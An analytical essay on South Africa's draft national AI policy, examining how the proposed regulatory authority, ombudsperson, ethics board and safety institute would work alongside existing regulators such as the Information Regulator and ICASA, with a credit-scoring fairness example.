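Regulations from 2000, since replaced, indicate what such an application involves. Under them, the National Treasury asked for the reasons for creating the entity, its intended mandate, its name, the responsible minister and a proposed date. For the Commission, the draft supplies a name, a minister and a rough mandate. The only reason it gives is a clause about the speed of AI development, which would hardly explain why the DCDT could not do the work itself.

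Once it had consent, the department could register a non-profit company under the Companies Act, with at least three directors. A body with its own statute would take longer, because the minister would have to take a bill to Cabinet and then through Parliament. If the body were a public entity, the finance minister would then add it to Schedule 3 of the *Public Finance Management Act, 1999*, and could classify it under section 48 by notice in the gazette. Parliament would approve the funding, most likely as a transfer within the DCDT's budget.

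The budget rules alone would have strained the DCDT's timetable. A listed entity must submit its budget to the minister six months before its financial year begins, unless the two agree on another period. To open on 1 April 2027, the start of Year 3 in the three-year plan, the Commission would have needed a budget by the end of September 2026, halfway through the year in which the department planned to begin designing it.

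A special Act would not easily exempt either body from these rules. The *Public Finance Management Act 1999* overrides any conflicting legislation, and a minister who wants to amend it must first consult the finance minister.

### What would need an Act of Parliament

The Commission could do nearly all of its work as a non-profit company, listed or not, or even as a unit in a department. It doesn't need a statute to hold meetings, advise the minister, draft policy or publish a progress report. Cabinet can order national departments to cooperate. Provinces and municipalities have their own constitutional powers, so the Commission would depend on their agreement unless Parliament legislated.

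Without an Act, the Ethics Board could write guidelines, study cases, consult company committees and publish its opinions, but it could not force a company to hand over records, change a biased system or pay a fine. Listing the board in Schedule 3 would subject it to rules about how it spends its own money but give it no authority over anyone else.

Existing statutes would also have limited the Ethics Board. Under the *Akani* ruling, a policy could not have given it the Information Regulator's power to enforce data protection. The board could have published its views on privacy, but neither the regulator nor a company that complied with POPIA would have had to follow them.

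It is unclear whether Parliament will pass an AI Act. In April 2026, Webber Wentzel thought a single Act unlikely in the near future. According to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026), the parliamentary committee was considering a proposal for one by November, but the officials rewriting the policy told MPs they had no mandate to brief them. An Act could create the Ethics Board directly, protect its members from dismissal and specify what it may enforce. Without one, it would be more accurate to drop the word "enforce" and propose an advisory board.

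## The AI Regulatory Authority and the AI Ombudsperson

The DCDT proposed an AI Regulatory Authority to check AI systems and an AI Ombudsperson Office to hear from people who object to an AI system's decision about them. Without the Authority's checks, an ethics board might write good guidelines but not learn whether companies follow them. Section 4.6 of the draft describes the Authority in two sentences and the Ombudsperson in one.

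### The Authority's tasks

The draft does not define monitoring, audits, certification, or gender and human rights impact assessments, though regulators use most of these terms in fairly settled ways.

Monitoring means watching a whole market. A regulator might keep a register of high-risk systems, require companies to report serious failures, and use the reports to decide which systems to examine more closely. This costs little per company but works only if reporting is mandatory.

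Section 7.2 requires high-risk and public-sector systems to be auditable and promises "open publication of AI audits". Auditors examine a single system by reading its documentation, running test cases and comparing its decisions with what happened afterwards. Publication would help researchers and journalists, but a full report on a bank's fraud detector would also help fraudsters, and the draft makes no exception for such cases.

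A certificate confirms that a system met a standard on a particular date. Section 8.3 calls for "periodic" certification, which is sensible because developers keep changing their systems. But without a rule about updates, a company could get one version certified in January and be running a very different one by June.

The draft also lacks a suitable standard for certification. Section 9.4.1.1 mentions ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and a risk management framework from the US standards institute, NIST. A lender could meet ISO/IEC 42001 by having good procedures and still use a credit score that treats women unfairly. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance and comes with no certificate.

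An impact assessment normally happens before anyone uses an AI system. The assessor works out whom the system could harm, which rights are at stake and how to reduce the danger. In a gender assessment of a credit-scoring system, the assessor might check whether it would rate women as risky borrowers if they had stopped working for some years to raise children.

Under Section 4.6, the Authority would conduct these assessments itself. This is an odd choice, because the company knows its system better, and the Authority would later audit systems whose risks it had already assessed. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gives the equivalent job to some organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies and lenders, and requires them to notify a regulator of the results. The draft could have done the same, with the Authority writing a template and checking a sample of completed assessments.

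### What an audit for fairness measures

The DCDT proposed that the Authority audit AI systems for fairness but did not specify how to measure it. The choice of measure matters because the same system can be fair by one common measure and unfair by another.

Suppose a lender uses a score to assess 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 800 of them would repay a loan, and in group B, 600 would. The lender gets these results:

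| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 400 |
| Approved, and repay | 720 | 360 |
| Refused | 200 | 600 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 80 | 240 |

An auditor who compares approval rates will find that the lender approved 80% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B, which looks bad. If she checks how many approved applicants repay, she will find 90% in both groups, so approval indicates the same chance of repayment in each. But among applicants who would have repaid, the lender refused 10% in group A (80 of 800) and 40% in group B (240 of 600), so a reliable borrower in group B was four times as likely to be turned away.

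The lender can't simply build a better score that passes every test. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that if two groups repay at different rates, a score that indicates the same chance of repayment in both must make at least one kind of error more often in one group, unless it predicts perfectly. Someone has to decide which inequality matters most. For loans, there is a good case for the measure based on people who would have repaid, because they are the ones with a real grievance. The Ethics Board could have made this decision for each type of system, and the Authority could then have applied it.

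Auditing a lender for fairness is also difficult in practice, because the lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid. The auditor has to estimate this, for example from how they repaid other lenders. The auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to. A South African identity number reveals a person's sex but not their race, and POPIA restricts the use of information about race. POPIA makes an exception for laws and other measures that protect people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination, which might cover a fairness audit.

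The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, allows more companies to use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. The Act previously allowed only developers of high-risk systems to do this. The South African draft has no equivalent permission, although section 9.4.2.1 requires frequent bias testing.

Section 9.4.2.1 also distinguishes bias that designers build in on purpose, which it treats as legitimate, from bias that gets in by mistake. The distinction makes some sense, since a credit score is supposed to favour people who are likely to repay. But a designer might deliberately include an applicant's home address because it helps to predict repayment. In South Africa, where apartheid laws assigned people to areas by race, an address can reveal a lot about a person's race. A good audit would measure how much the address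 improves the prediction and check whether the lender could do nearly as well without it.

### Who would audit, certify or license?

The draft gives most of the Authority's tasks to other bodies as well:

| Task | Who would do it (section of the draft) |
|---|---|
| Monitor compliance | Regulatory Authority (4.6); "AI Regulatory Council" (4.7); Ethics Board (7.1); DCDT (4.5); Human Rights Commission, for human rights law (4.5) |
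| Audit systems | Regulatory Authority (4.6); Ethics Board (7.1); ICASA, in communications (4.7) |
| Certify systems | Regulatory Authority (4.6); "independent oversight body" (9.4.2) |
| Assess effects on gender equality and human rights | Regulatory Authority (4.6); Ethics Board (7.1) |
| License high-risk systems | Nobody named; an option "with standards bodies" (9.6.2.1) |

The "Regulatory Council" is probably the Authority under another name, since section 4.7 lists it in the place where section 4.2 has the Authority.

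There is a good argument for having an independent certifier, although it too could be a duplicate. A regulator that has certified a system will be reluctant to announce later that the system is unfair. The DCDT could have let outside bodies issue certificates while the Authority approved those bodies and audited systems already in use.

The state broadcaster's Channel Africa reported that the Regulatory Authority would be "independent". The draft uses that word for the Ethics Board and the certifying body, but never for the Authority. Independence would matter because the Authority would audit government systems as well as private ones, and the DCDT is supposed to promote the use of AI in government.

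Licensing would be the strictest control on the list because a company couldn't sell its product until it had a licence, whereas it might still be able to sell without a certificate. Standards bodies can write the technical requirements, but they don't normally decide who may do business, so Parliament would have to give a regulator that power. The regulator would also need enough staff to avoid long delays. If 500 high-risk systems needed a licence and it could assess 50 a year, the last applicant would wait ten years.

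The overlaps would be a nuisance for companies. A mobile operator that uses AI to decide who gets a phone contract could face audits by the Authority, the Ethics Board and ICASA. Webber Wentzel advised companies to set up one AI governance framework under a senior official instead of running a separate compliance process for each regulator. Section 4.7 mentions "shared audit infrastructure", which could spare regulators from repeating each other's work if one team tested a system and gave the results to all the regulators concerned. Each regulator could then draw its own legal conclusions.

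### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act separates the check before a high-risk system goes on sale, called conformity assessment, from the supervision afterwards, called market surveillance.

For most of the sensitive uses that the Act lists in Annex III, including credit scoring, the developer does the first check itself. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, a law firm's copy of the provision, this procedure does not involve a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has approved to assess products. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the developer confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, then uses the technical documentation to check the AI system, and also verifies the system's design and development process.

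National market surveillance authorities take over once the system is on the market. They can demand documents, test a system and order a company to fix or withdraw it. For a bank's credit-scoring system, the authority is normally the country's existing financial supervisor.

The EU usually separates certification from auditing, but when the police or immigration authorities want to use certain biometric systems that require an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The South African Authority would have routinely both certified and audited AI systems.

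The South African plan was stricter on paper than the EU's rules. Section 9.4.1 calls for independent certification of high-risk systems, while the EU mostly trusts developers to assess their own. Self-assessment saves money but relies heavily on developers' honesty. The EU's experience suggests that certification would have been difficult to start quickly.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

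- **2 August 2026:** most of the Act's rules began to apply.
- **2 December 2027:** the rules for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring, will apply.
- **2 August 2028:** the rules will apply to high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety laws.

The Annex III rules were due to take effect in August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the EU postponed them in an amending law that came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline. The EU blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national systems for conformity assessment. The European Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023, but the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

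The DCDT's three-year plan scheduled rules for high-risk uses to take effect by March 2027, eight months before the EU's new date. South Africa could have borrowed the European standards only once they existed. An authority that opened in 2027 would have done better to audit a few important systems first and leave certification until there were definite standards to certify against.

### What a complainant would need

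Under section 4.6, the Ombudsperson would "allow affected individuals to challenge AI-driven decisions and to receive redress". Redress can mean a correction, a new decision, an apology or money. Michalsons reasonably interpreted the section to mean that people could seek "compensation or corrections", but the DCDT did not specify either.

The word "individuals" seems to exclude companies. A shop owner who applied for a loan in her own name could complain, but she might not be able to if she had applied through a registered company. The Superfund would compensate both individuals and "entities". The draft also doesn't define an AI-driven decision. A bank could argue that the term doesn't apply if an employee clicks "approve" or "refuse" after seeing the score, even if the employee always follows the score.

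People cannot challenge an AI system unless they know that a company or department has used one. Two sections of the draft require a plain-language notice, but they differ in scope. Section 7.2 appears to require it for public-sector and high-risk systems, while section 9.6.2.1 would have organisations notify people whenever "AI systems impact them". The narrower requirement is better, because under the broader one people would receive notices about spam filters and film recommendations and would soon stop reading them.

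After the notice comes the explanation. The DCDT wanted systems to be "sufficiently" explainable but did not describe what would be enough. For a complaint, a person mainly needs to know:

- which facts about her counted most, and where they came from;
- what would have led to a different decision;
- who can review the decision, and by when she has to ask.

This is much less than a full account of how the model works, so a company could usually provide it without revealing trade secrets. Section 7.1 would help with the last item, since it requires institutions to name an official or entity accountable for each AI system. The draft also says people should have the option of dealing with a human "where feasible". The law firm Deneys concluded from the draft's rules on human oversight that lenders would need robust human review of credit assessments made with AI.

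### Would the Ombudsperson's rulings bind anyone?

The draft does not specify whether the AI Ombudsperson's decisions would be binding. South Africa has several ombuds and similar offices, and whether their decisions are binding depends on where their powers come from.

The Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government, gets her powers from the Constitution. In 2016, the Constitutional Court held that President Jacob Zuma had to comply with the Public Protector's remedial action over public money spent on his private home at Nkandla, unless a court set that action aside. The Pension Funds Adjudicator's powers come from an Act, which treats the adjudicator's decisions like court judgments. Industry ombuds can bind the companies in their schemes because the companies agreed to this when they joined.

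An AI Ombudsperson set up by a policy would have none of these powers, and the companies that expected to lose the most complaints would be the least likely to accept its rulings voluntarily.

If Parliament created the ombudsperson's office by statute, the law should probably let the office order a new decision, with corrected information and a human reviewer, and let both sides appeal to a court. The office should be more reluctant to order a particular outcome, because if it forces a bank to make a loan and the borrower defaults, the bank bears the loss.

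The power to obtain evidence is at least as important. An ombud who could not see the data and test results behind a decision would have to take the company's word for how the system worked, and a binding ruling based on that would be worth little. The draft does not mention this power.

### A loan refused by a score

A hypothetical customer, Naledi, uses a bank's app to apply for a R40,000 loan to repair her car. The bank rejects her within a minute, based on an automated score. A credit bureau, which keeps records of people's debts, may have listed an account as unpaid after she paid it off. The model may give people from her township lower scores than their repayment records justify. Or the score may be accurate, and she cannot afford the loan.

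Section 7.1 of the draft lists credit scoring as a high-risk example, so the bank would have to send Naledi a plain-language notice of the automated decision, her rights and how to challenge it. It would also have to explain the decision in a way she could understand. If the explanation mentioned the unpaid account, she could spot the mistake at once. If it mentioned her address, she might become suspicious, but she would learn nothing from "you do not meet our criteria".

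It could also be unclear who has to explain a decision. Section 9.6.2.1 puts the duty on AI developers, but the bank may have bought its score from a foreign company that has no dealings with her. Section 7.1 puts the duty on both developers and the organisations that use their systems, which would work better.

Naledi could then go to the Ombudsperson. The draft does not require her to complain to the bank first, and it sets no fee or deadline. If the bank cooperated, the office could find the false entry and ask for a new decision. It would struggle more with the township problem, because one refusal is very weak evidence of a pattern. The office would need a fairness audit by the Regulatory Authority, covering the results of thousands of applications, but the draft gives the Ombudsperson no right to request one.

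If the entry was false, she should get a correction and a new decision. If she had meanwhile borrowed from a more expensive lender, she might also ask for the extra interest, though probably from the bank or the bureau rather than the Superfund, since it would be fairly clear who was responsible. If the score was accurate, a good explanation might be all she could expect.

Today, Naledi would start with the bank. Under the National Credit Act of 2005, a lender must give an applicant the main reason for a refusal in writing, but only if she asks. If the decision relied on a bad credit record, the lender must also tell her which bureau supplied it. She can then dispute the entry with the bureau and apply again. This process works quite well for the false entry, but she might not learn from the main reason that a machine made the decision.

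The Act also forbids scoring models based on grounds of unfair discrimination, such as race. Otherwise, lenders may choose their own models and refuse loans on reasonable commercial grounds.

If the bank did not help, she could complain free of charge to the National Financial Ombud Scheme, which opened in 2024 as a merger of four industry ombuds. The scheme could look into an incorrect record or a complaint the bank had ignored. It would be less likely to overturn the refusal, since financial ombuds have generally left lending decisions to the bank unless the bank handled the application improperly.

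The Information Regulator could investigate whether the bank had used her data lawfully. Section 71 of POPIA restricts some decisions based only on automated profiling, including profiling of a person's creditworthiness. The regulator could order the bank to correct her data or change how it used them, but not to lend her money.

Naledi could take a discrimination claim to an equality court, where she would not need a lawyer. If she presented enough evidence to make discrimination plausible, the bank would have to prove that it had not discriminated or that the discrimination was fair. The court can award damages and order an audit of the bank's practices. Getting that evidence would be difficult, since Naledi knows only about her own application.

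For the false entry, the Ombudsperson would have added little beyond a simpler place to complain, and perhaps staff who understood credit models better. It could have helped more with the township problem. An office that received complaints from across the country might have noticed that the same bank kept refusing reliable borrowers from the same areas, and an audit could then have tested whether the model was the cause. For that, the office would have needed access to the bank's data and a formal link to the Authority, and the draft includes neither. The notice would have helped Naledi in either case, and Parliament could require banks to send one without creating an ombudsperson.

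## The Information Regulator, ICASA and other existing regulators

The seven new bodies would have worked alongside regulators that already have legal powers. In sections 4.5 and 4.7 of the draft, the DCDT gave AI roles to the Information Regulator, ICASA (which regulates telecoms, broadcasting and postal services) and several others. Unlike a new authority, these regulators could have started at once on any task their own Acts already covered, but some of the tasks went beyond those Acts.

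### The Information Regulator's powers

POPIA covers organisations that process personal information, whether or not they use AI. A company that trains a model on customer records must have a specific purpose, use no more information than it needs, and delete the information once that purpose is served. Deletion is difficult for AI developers because, although a company can quickly delete a customer's record from a database, it may have to retrain the model to remove what it learned from that record. *InfoReg unpacks regulatory complexities posed by AI* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Tshepo Boikanyo, the regulator's executive for POPIA, said AI models often retain personal information beyond its intended purpose.

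The Information Regulator can act on a complaint or on its own initiative. It can summon witnesses, demand information and, with a warrant, search premises. If it finds a breach, it can issue an enforcement notice that orders the company to change its practices or stop processing the information. The company then has 30 days to appeal to the High Court. Ignoring a notice is an offence, and the regulator can respond with an administrative fine of up to R10 million. It can also sue for damages on behalf of someone whose information a company mishandled, without having to prove intent or negligence.

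For most breaches, this means the regulator must first issue an order and can fine a company only if it disobeys. The fines are also modest. *SA's data legislation advancing but gaps remain* (Tredger, 2026) mentions a recent R1 million fine on First National Bank after an incident that compromised clients' data. That is a trivial sum for one of the country's largest banks, although the publicity may have done more harm.

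A dispute over school-leaving exam results could narrow the Information Regulator's reach over AI. The regulator tried to stop the media from publishing the results, which identify pupils by examination number, but the Pretoria High Court ruled against it. It then applied for leave to appeal (Lifestyle and Tech, *South Africa data protection recent developments and enforcement trends*, 2026). Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, a professor of cyber law and one of the regulator's first members, thinks the judges may have got it wrong. He argues that an examination number is personal information under section 1 of POPIA (Mzekandaba, *InfoReg must not be AI regulator, says ex-member*, 2026).

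AI developers often replace the names in their training data with code numbers. If the appeal judges decide that a number is not personal information when only some people can match it to a name, developers could argue that POPIA does not protect much of this data.

### How section 71 works

POPIA has one section written specifically for automated decisions. Section 71 protects a person against a decision that meets all of these conditions:

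- it has legal consequences for the person or affects them to a substantial degree;
- it rests solely on automated processing of personal information;
- the purpose of the processing is to profile the person, for example their creditworthiness, health, location or performance at work.

Section 71 of POPIA also protects companies, because they can have personal information under the Act. If software refused a registered company credit, the company could rely on that section, but the draft policy would let only "individuals" go to the AI Ombudsperson.

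On its own, this rule would prohibit most fully automated credit scoring, but it has broad exceptions. A company may make a fully automated decision in connection with a contract if it gives the person what they asked for. It may also refuse the request if it takes appropriate measures to protect the person's interests. Those measures must give the person a chance to make representations and enough information about the "underlying logic" to do so. The other exception covers decisions governed by a law or code of conduct with its own safeguards.

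A bank may therefore let software refuse a loan, as in Naledi's case, as long as it explains the logic and lets her respond. Section 71 does not expressly require a human to reconsider the decision, so the bank might meet its duty by entering Naledi's corrections into the same software and sending her the new result. The European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, gives people in her position a right to human intervention.

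The word "solely" leaves the largest gap, because section 71 does not specify how carefully an employee must review each result before confirming it. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the same gap in EU law in 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. South African courts could adopt this reasoning but do not have to.

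POPIA requires companies to tell people why they are collecting information, but it does not specifically require them to disclose that software will use it to make a decision. Section 71 also does not help people harmed by an AI system that has not profiled them, such as someone who follows bad medical advice from a chatbot.

In section 9.6.2.1 of the draft, the DCDT called section 71 a "useful tool" for explainability and transparency. Section 71 is useful, but mainly to people who already suspect that a machine made the decision. The notices the DCDT proposed in section 9.6.2.1 would have made it much more useful.

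The regulator could improve matters without a new Act, because POPIA lets it issue binding industry codes of conduct, which must include safeguards for automated decisions. It approved codes for banks and for credit bureaus in 2022. A revised banking code could probably require lenders to disclose automated refusals and have an employee reconsider them on request.

### Misinformation is mostly outside its mandate

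Section 9.3.1.1 of the draft would "strengthen the work of the Information Regulator" against misinformation, disinformation and other harmful online practices. POPIA covers only part of this work, although the wording implies that the regulator already does it.

A deepfake of a real person uses that person's face or voice, which are personal information. POPIA requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and not misleading, and the person can ask for its correction or deletion. A false claim about a vaccine or a vote count usually contains no personal information, so POPIA usually does not cover it. POPIA also exempts purely personal activity and some journalism. Even where POPIA applies, the Information Regulator cannot easily serve a notice on an anonymous account run from another country.

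Parliament could widen the Information Regulator's mandate, but the regulator is poorly suited to the job. Ruling on whether political claims are true would draw it into constant disputes over freedom of expression, and its privacy work would probably suffer. The Film and Publication Board already has powers over some harmful online content, including intimate images shared without consent, but the DCDT did not include it in either of its lists of relevant regulators. The DCDT's other proposal in the same passage, clear legal recourse against deepfakes, would do more for victims than a general campaign against misinformation.

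### What ICASA could do under its present Acts

Section 4.7 "actively repositions" ICASA to oversee AI in telecoms and broadcasting, including content recommendation, network management and advertising. ICASA would require algorithmic impact assessments for high-risk systems that its licensees use, help develop technical standards, and offer sandboxes.

The DCDT chose a weak legal route for the ICASA part of the draft. Section 3 of the Electronic Communications Act of 2005 lets the communications minister make policies and issue policy directions for the sector. ICASA must consider these when it uses its powers, but this duty does not require it to follow them. Malatsi published the AI draft under the Constitution instead, so ICASA would have had no duty under the Act to consider its part unless he had later reissued that part under section 3.

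Technical standards are the easiest of the new tasks because the Act already lets ICASA set standards to ensure that communications equipment works together and does not cause harmful interference. If operators used AI to share radio frequencies, ICASA could set limits on interference and require tests. It could not use this power to require that a broadcaster's software be fair, because fairness is not a technical property of the equipment.

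ICASA could also oversee much of the use of AI in network management. For example, a mobile operator might use AI to switch off spare capacity at quiet times to save electricity. If the system did this mostly in poor areas and calls there began to drop, ICASA could act under its minimum standards for service quality. It could do so by measuring the dropped calls, without needing to understand the model.

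ICASA could probably also require algorithmic impact assessments, by making regulations or changing licence conditions, but it would have to tie them to something its Acts regulate, such as service quality or the treatment of subscribers. The assessments could cover how an operator's software handles complaints, but probably not the software it uses to hire accountants, even though hiring software can do serious harm.

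AI in content is harder for ICASA to regulate. ICASA enforces a code of conduct for broadcasters, but a traditional television channel shows everyone the same programme, so it has little use for a recommendation system. The Electronic Communications Act requires broadcasters to follow an advertising code that an industry body writes and administers. ICASA can deal with complaints against broadcasters that don't belong to that body, but it doesn't decide what the code should require of AI.

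ICASA can support sandboxes within limits. It can let a company test a service on temporary radio frequencies, and it can exempt some types of service from licensing, but it cannot suspend POPIA or consumer law during a trial. A company testing AI on real subscribers would still need to satisfy the Information Regulator about how it used their data.

### The companies without a licence

Most of ICASA's power comes from licences, and many of the companies that matter most for AI have none. Netflix, YouTube and TikTok use recommendation systems but do not hold South African broadcasting licences. Google and Meta sell much of the country's online advertising without one, and OpenAI does not need an ICASA licence to offer ChatGPT.

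ICASA can sometimes regulate an unlicensed company indirectly. If a licensed operator buys network software from a foreign developer, ICASA can hold the operator to its service standards, and the operator can write the same standards into its contract with the developer. This doesn't work when the AI company deals directly with the public.

Section 4.7 would therefore have produced uneven rules. A licensed broadcaster might have had to assess the recommendations in its streaming app, while YouTube could have recommended videos to the same viewer without any assessment. The DCDT partly acknowledged the limit by referring to systems "in its domain" and "used by licensees", but it did not say who would oversee other systems.

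TechCentral reported in May 2026 that Malatsi planned to advance an Electronic Communications Amendment Bill to modernise licensing and deal with the merging of telecoms, broadcasting and internet services. His department was also finalising a policy on audio-visual services. If these measures bring streaming services under ICASA, the regulator could also regulate their recommendation systems.

### Competition, finance and human rights

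Under section 4.7, the Competition Commission would handle fairness in digital markets. Its powers do not depend on licences, so it can investigate companies that ICASA cannot. Its inquiry into media and digital platforms, which ended in November 2025, examined how search engines, social networks and AI companies affect news publishers. Google agreed to a R688 million support package for South African media. But the Commission's concern is competition, and it has no general power to correct a biased system on the grounds that it treats people unfairly.

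The financial regulators would cover AI in fintech (technology used in financial services). The Reserve Bank's Prudential Authority supervises the safety of banks and insurers, and the Financial Sector Conduct Authority (FSCA) supervises how financial companies treat customers. Both can issue binding standards, so they could regulate AI in their sector without waiting for an AI Act. In November 2025 they published a joint study in which about half of banks, but fewer than a tenth of insurers, reported using AI.

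Section 9.4.1.1 adds a role in managing operational risks, together with the Financial Sector Contingency Forum, where regulators and the industry plan for crises. This is a sensible use of an existing body, because if several banks relied on the same AI provider and it failed, their backup plans might all depend on the same few alternatives.

Under section 4.5, the South African Human Rights Commission would monitor AI systems for compliance with human rights law and address their biases. It can investigate complaints from any sector and bring discrimination cases to an equality court in its own name. This could help people like Naledi, because the commission can gather evidence from many applicants. But it is not a technical regulator and would need outside experts to test a credit model.

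### Who would sit on the Forum?

The National AI Regulatory Forum would coordinate "oversight, standards, and ethical guidance" among existing regulators, while each kept its own responsibilities. The DCDT listed its members in section 4.7, then gave a different list of relevant regulators in section 9.4.1.1:

| Body | Forum member (4.7) | Listed as relevant regulator (9.4.1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Information Regulator | Yes | Yes |
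| ICASA | Yes | Yes |
| Competition Commission | Yes | Yes |
| Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) | Yes | Yes |
| Reserve Bank | Yes | No, but the text above the list mentions it |
| FSCA | Yes | No |
| Department of Trade, Industry and Competition | Yes | No |
| Environmental Management Inspectorate | No | Yes |
| Human Rights Commission | No | No |

The list in section 9.4.1.1 begins with "These include", so it may not be complete, but some of the differences are still hard to explain. The environmental inspectors could be useful because data centres use a lot of water and electricity, but the DCDT gave them no seat on the Forum. It also listed them under the "Department of Environmental Affairs", a name the government stopped using in 2019. The CSIR is a research council, not a regulator, although its technical knowledge would help the others.

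Leaving out the Human Rights Commission is a more serious mistake, because bias is one of the draft's main concerns and section 4.5 makes the commission responsible for addressing it. The National Credit Regulator is also missing, even though it enforces the National Credit Act and the DCDT used credit scoring as a standard example of high-risk AI. The trade department, which oversees that regulator, could represent it, but the department does not investigate lenders itself.

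### A department coordinating independent regulators

The DCDT would coordinate the Forum, which creates a problem for members that are supposed to be independent of government. The Information Regulator's *Annual Performance Plan 2026/27* (2026) describes the regulator as independent and subject only to the law and the Constitution. The regulator answers to the National Assembly and not to a minister, as its *Strategic Plan 2025/2026* (2025) also notes. Section 192 of the Constitution requires an independent authority to regulate broadcasting, which is ICASA's job, and section 224 protects the independence of the Reserve Bank.

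Independent regulators can meet a department without giving up their independence. They need to know what the government plans, and the DCDT would need to hear where the law is failing. Problems would start if the Forum discussed individual cases or agreed on enforcement priorities. Section 4.7 proposes "joint compliance protocols" and "cross-sector task teams", which could easily lead to both. The DCDT promotes AI, runs systems that must comply with POPIA, and channels ICASA's funding through its budget, so a regulator might hesitate to open a case that the DCDT, as coordinator, disliked.

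The Information Regulator has shown that it can resist this kind of pressure. In 2023 it fined the Department of Justice R5 million, although its own funding comes through that department's budget. Snail ka Mtuze told Mzekandaba that the regulator had earlier met with the department and asked it nicely to comply, but this had not been enough. He also considered the result weak because one part of the state was paying the money back into the state's account.

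Britain avoided most of this problem when its competition, privacy and communications regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020. The financial regulator joined a year later. The regulators run it themselves, and no government department is a member. South Africa could do the same by rotating the chair among the regulators and inviting the DCDT only to discussions of policy. The regulators wouldn't need an Act to meet, but they would have to check their confidentiality rules before sharing audit evidence.

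South Africa's Treasury and financial regulators already coordinate through the Intergovernmental Fintech Working Group, which has run a sandbox since 2020. The AI Forum could have extended that sandbox to other regulators instead of designing its own.

### Staff, money and workload

The Information Regulator would have been central to the DCDT's plan, but it is small. In March 2025 it had 92 staff and a 2024/25 budget of R110 million, 70% of which went on salaries, according to Malinga (2025). That left about R33 million for everything else, including offices, computers, investigations and court cases. Michalsons put the staff at about 100, with plans to hire 40 more, and the next year's budget at R136 million.

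The *Information Regulator* page on vulekamali, the official budget portal, shows R271.48 million for 2025/26. This is almost exactly twice the amount that Michalsons reported, so the portal probably counts the money twice. If it made the same error for 2026/27, the real budget for that year is about R140 million.

The workload has grown faster than the budget. Organisations must tell the regulator when someone gains unauthorised access to personal information, and these reports alone have increased sharply:

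| Financial year | Budget | Reports of security compromises |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | R110 million | 1,727 |
| 2025/26 | R136 million | 2,500 (estimate) |
| 2026/27 | About R140 million (if the portal double-counts) | More than 3,000 (forecast) |

The first two counts come from the Information Regulator's *Annual Performance Plan 2025/2026* (2025). *POPIA still holds you accountable if AI causes a breach* (Duby, 2026), an article by an executive at the software company Cloudera, gives the forecast and says the regulator received over 1,220 reports between April and August 2026. If the forecast is right, reports will have risen by about 74% in two years and the budget by just over a quarter.

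The regulator is also short of members, who lead it and take its main decisions. POPIA provides for a chairperson and four other members. In a February 2026 media invitation, the Information Regulator (2026) named a chairperson, one full-time member and one part-time member, which suggests two vacancies.

Low compliance with simpler duties suggests that AI rules would need active enforcement. According to the 2025/26 plan, only 41% of public bodies and 2% of private ones had registered an information officer, the person responsible for compliance. Many of the two million private bodies are probably tiny, so the 2% figure overstates the problem. Still, a rule requiring every company to notify people about its AI systems would be hard to enforce if the regulator did not know whom to contact.

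Despite these limits, the regulator has become more willing to use its powers. Besides fining First National Bank, it ruled in 2026 that a vocational college had broken POPIA through an accidental internal leak, as Bizcommunity's *Accidental data leaks are still PoPIA violations* reports. Ahmore Burger-Smidt, a lawyer at Werksmans, saw signs of firmer enforcement in the plan the regulator presented to Parliament in May. These cases mostly concern conventional failures to protect data, whereas testing a credit model for bias requires statisticians and access to the model.

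Mukelani Dimba, the Information Regulator's executive for education and communication, told Mzekandaba that companies invite the regulator into sandboxes only when they are about to expand a system, which is too late. He wanted thorough audits of who develops AI systems, where, and how those systems use personal information. The Forum could easily have fixed the timing by inviting the regulator whenever a company applied to enter a shared sandbox.

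Pansy Tlakula, the chairperson, said in the same article that the lack of a national AI policy made AI "a free for all". This overstates the problem, because POPIA, which her office enforces, already binds companies that use personal information in AI. She is right about systems that use no personal information and about questions POPIA leaves open, such as how accurate a system must be.

Snail ka Mtuze favours an independent AI institute that would work with the Information Regulator on data matters, rather than making the Information Regulator the AI regulator as well. He wants the President to create the institute by proclamation and give it "certain powers", with legislation to follow. The President can use a proclamation to set up an office within the public service. That office could recruit experts and advise other regulators, but it could not have power over private companies until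 the legislation was passed.

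## The National AI Safety Institute and the AI-powered monitoring centre

Two of the seven proposed bodies would not have regulated anyone. The National AI Safety Institute would have researched the dangers of AI and written guidance on them, which was a sensible idea that South Africa could have tried on a small scale. The Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre would have used AI to track how efficiently clinics, government offices and other services deal with the public. This had little to do with governing AI and raised privacy problems that the DCDT did not address.

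### Guidelines, playbooks and standards

Under section 4.6, the Safety Institute would advance the "science of AI safety", which covers what AI systems can do, how they fail and which safeguards work. It would turn this research into guidelines.

Section 9.3.1.1 adds "playbooks", which are plans for who does what when something goes wrong. If an AI tool that hospitals use to calculate doses started giving wrong answers, a playbook would set out who switches it off, who warns other hospitals and how staff calculate doses in the meantime. A good playbook draws on past failures, but the draft does not require anyone to report failures to the institute. Section 9.3.1 does require reports on the government's AI deployments. These would show which departments use AI, but not necessarily where it had gone wrong.

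Section 7.3 provides for "safety standards", which auditors can test companies against, instead of guidelines, which companies can ignore. The Regulatory Authority had no suitable standard for its certificates, and the institute could have helped to write one. The institute should have left certification to others, because developers will probably tell a researcher more about their failures than someone who can refuse them a certificate.

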